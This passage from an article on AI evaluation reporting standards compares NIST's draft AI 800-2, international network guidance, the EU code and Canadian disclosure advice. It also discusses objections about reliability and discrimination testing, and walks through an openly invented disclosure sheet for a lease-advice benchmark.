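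The table compares their main requirements. The entries for the draft are based on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which discusses the draft's practices one by one.

| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | International network |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing tests** | Define the objective, then select benchmarks that meet it | Define what the test measures and what it leaves out. Where possible, read the items. Consider their difficulty, number, diversity, coverage and risk of contamination |
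| **Scoring** | Choose the number of attempts per item, and document the settings | Use the same criteria and graders for every model. Document the metric and how it combines repeated attempts |
| **Uncertainty** | Allow for randomness in the model's answers and in the choice of items | Report standard errors or intervals |
| **Disclosure** | Share the evaluation's details, consider reporting results for individual items, and qualify any claims. Releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice | Keep full logs of the model's and the judge's outputs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings |
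| **Main exclusions** | Anything other than automated benchmarks. The focus is on capabilities, though many practices also apply to properties such as robustness | Building new benchmarks, interpreting results, red teaming, agent tests, expert assessments, tests of a model's tendencies, studies of how much AI helps people, and open-world evaluations |

Both documents are more useful for scoring transparency than for scenario diversity. The network says that more diverse items support broader conclusions, but it doesn't specify how to measure diversity or ask evaluators to publish how many items of each kind they used. Ganhotra's proposed audit trail has the same gap.

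The network asks evaluators to keep their logs, but outsiders need access to those logs to use them to correct a score, as Liu did for HAL.

Under the network's rules, evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model should do so on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

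This prevents an evaluator from fitting the prompt to the test, but it makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. With 200 unrelated items and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If only 50 items remain for the final test, it doubles to about 11. The network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the size of each set matters more.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on March 31, and the network's document still cited the draft in July. As of early December, NIST's list of updates from its AI centre didn't show a final version, although it didn't show the January draft either, so this isn't conclusive. The centre has also begun work on another kind of evaluation. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's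 ability to do something. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

### Objections to NIST's draft

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and pays too little attention to reliability. Two agents could each succeed in 70% of attempts, but the first might always complete the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70% of tasks and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

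The researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective with four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changes in wording or conditions, can tell when it's likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Measuring these would require varying the test conditions through repeated runs and reworded requests. In the researchers' study of 14 leading models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with a failed connection but made mistakes when someone reworded the request.

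This is a persuasive argument for testing agents repeatedly if they will work unsupervised. The evidence is less complete, since the researchers call their findings preliminary and used only a few benchmarks. They also found scoring errors can distort measures of reliability. If a benchmark marks a correct answer wrong, an agent that was rightly confident will look overconfident. After the researchers removed faulty τ-bench tasks, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

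In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations object that the draft leaves evaluators free to ignore discrimination. They argue that even a well-run evaluation will miss discrimination if nobody decides to look for it. The alliance had tested whether language models steered home buyers of different races towards different areas, and concluded that existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect this. It wants evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for discrimination and report results for each legally protected group.

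The letter describes two practical problems but gives no figures from the housing test. Manual checks found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also worried that a provider could withdraw its judge model and break the evaluation, so it wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. Some of the alliance's proposals would "require" evaluators to act, but a voluntary guide can only make recommendations.

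A smaller objection is that insurers, certification bodies and other non-technical readers also depend on evaluation results, as the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies that sign it make specific commitments. As the network notes, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than, for example, a fault in the harness, and external validity means the result holds under real conditions.

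External validity depends on scenario diversity, because a company can't show that a result holds in practice if its test leaves out most of the situations in which people will use the model. Reproducibility requires a written scoring rule, but the public may still be unable to see it. A company could show a regulator everything needed to repeat a test and publish only the score.

### A completed disclosure sheet

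The Canadian government gives a more specific list for public reports in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks evaluators to disclose the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest, as well as the version and prompt of any judge model they use. Evaluators who need to keep their items private should explain how they created and checked them.

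The sheet below combines these requests with those of NIST, the network and the Princeton researchers. LeaseCheck, its models and its results are invented.

| Field | LeaseCheck 1.2.0 |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Help advice charities choose a model to answer private renters' questions about their leases |
| **Target population** | Questions in English from private renters in England. Excludes social housing, other languages and court cases |
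| **Choice of scenarios** | 400 random cases from a charity's 2025 records, stratified by kind of question. Each has one lease and three questions |
| **Split** | One case for exploration, 299 for tuning, 100 for the final test |
| **Excluded items** | Two further cases (six questions), because the law changed before testing |
| **Model and settings** | Model X, October 1 version, through the developer's API on November 12–14, 2026. Temperature 1, limit of 4,000 tokens, safeguards on, no tools or web access |
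| **Prompt and harness** | Best of four prompts on the tuning cases. The prompts, code and version history are public |
| **Pass threshold** | The response must match an answer that two housing lawyers approved and cite the right clause. No partial credit |
| **Judge model** | Judge Y, June 3 version, temperature 0, public prompt. Agreed with lawyers on 184 of 200 responses (κ = 0.79) |
| **Attempts** | Three per question, all with equal weight |
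| **Refusals and errors** | 27 refusals count as failures, as do nine requests that still failed after two retries |
| **Averaging** | Each kind of question counts in proportion to its share of the charity's requests |
| **Score** | 79%, with a 95% margin of error of 5 points that allows for similar results within a case |
| **Consistency** | Of 300 questions, the model passed 186 every time, failed 48 every time and had mixed results on 66 |
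| **Published data** | 20 random tuning cases with personal details removed, and marks for every final question |
| **Withheld data** | Final cases and full logs, to protect privacy and limit contamination. An independent auditor has access |
| **Conflicts of interest** | The charity paid for the test. The evaluator receives no money from AI developers |
| **Supported claim** | The model correctly answers about four in five questions of this kind. The test doesn't show whether renters would act on the answers |

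A second table describes the final test's mix of questions:

| Kind of question | Share of real requests | Questions in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and fees | 40% | 90 | 90% |
| Repairs | 30% | 90 | 80% |
| Ending a lease | 20% | 60 | 70% |
| Eviction notices | 10% | 60 | 50% |

This table lets a service that deals only with evictions see that the relevant score is 50%, not 79%, although neither the network nor ISED specifically asks for a count of each kind of item. With 60 questions from 20 cases, the margin of error for the 50% score would be about 14 points.

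Readers can also check the effects of the evaluator's choices. The simple average over all 900 attempts is 75%, and leaving out the refusals and failed requests would raise it to 78%. The model passed all three attempts on only 62% of the questions. A charity would want to know this before letting the model answer renters without supervision.

### Costs and box-ticking

Much of the sheet takes almost no effort to fill in because the evaluator already knows the answers or the software records them. Some entries depend on tests that take much more work. Trying four prompts on 897 tuning questions takes 3,588 responses, about four times as many as the final test. If a lawyer needs five minutes to grade a response, comparing the judge with human grades on 200 responses takes about 17 hours. A fuller test of reliability might require running every final question five times in three wordings, which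 would take 4,500 responses instead of 900.

The network doesn't say which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. It seems reasonable to start with the scoring rule, the settings and the number of items of each kind, since a small evaluator can disclose them all. It could then say that it hadn't compared its judge with human graders, which is more useful than leaving the row out.

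A completed sheet can still describe a poor benchmark. LeaseCheck's evaluator could have filled in every row for a benchmark of 300 questions about rent. Standard forms also encourage people to aim at meeting the form's requirements. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents templates drafted for NIST. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more often but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

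*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to put evaluation results into a shared format, combines results from the Every Eval Ever database with information about benchmarks and models. Its system checks whether a result includes the basic settings needed to repeat it. For tests that don't involve agents, the only required settings are the temperature and the maximum response length, so a developer could disclose both and pass without saying how it graded the answers.

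Reports rarely meet even this low standard. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. The researchers also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included none.

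These figures may make disclosure look worse than it is. Many of the records come from leaderboards and automatic converters, so they could lack a setting that a developer disclosed elsewhere. The median benchmark in the database has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, but this figure partly reflects gaps in the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card, so the median benchmark had no card to supply many of the missing details.

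### Do standards change what evaluators do?

Shared formats have spread more through databases and conversion tools than through developers filling them in themselves. The Evaluation Cards database has about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, and converters can import results from HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators haven't widely adopted documentation they must complete by hand, so they designed their system to extract most of the information automatically.

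There is little direct evidence that the new standards have changed practice. Most are less than a year old, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of 12 benchmark papers is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the standards' effects. Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026) proposes a way to find out whether AI standards achieve their goals but doesn't report results. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* summarises one of the report's concerns, that AI standards often lack clear metrics.

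Standards will probably have more effect when someone can refuse a score that doesn't meet them. Terminal-Bench can reject submissions without the required records, and NIST sets common metrics for everyone in its blind tests. Government buyers could also make disclosure a condition of purchase. NIST's AI centre has agreed to support evaluations in federal procurement, although this doesn't necessarily mean suppliers will have to follow AI 800-2.

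To test whether disclosure sheets help outsiders reproduce scores, a leaderboard could require a sheet for a random half of new submissions. Outsiders would then try to recompute the scores in both groups from the saved outputs. If they didn't succeed more often with the sheets, the leaderboard would have good reason to change the sheet before requiring it from everyone.
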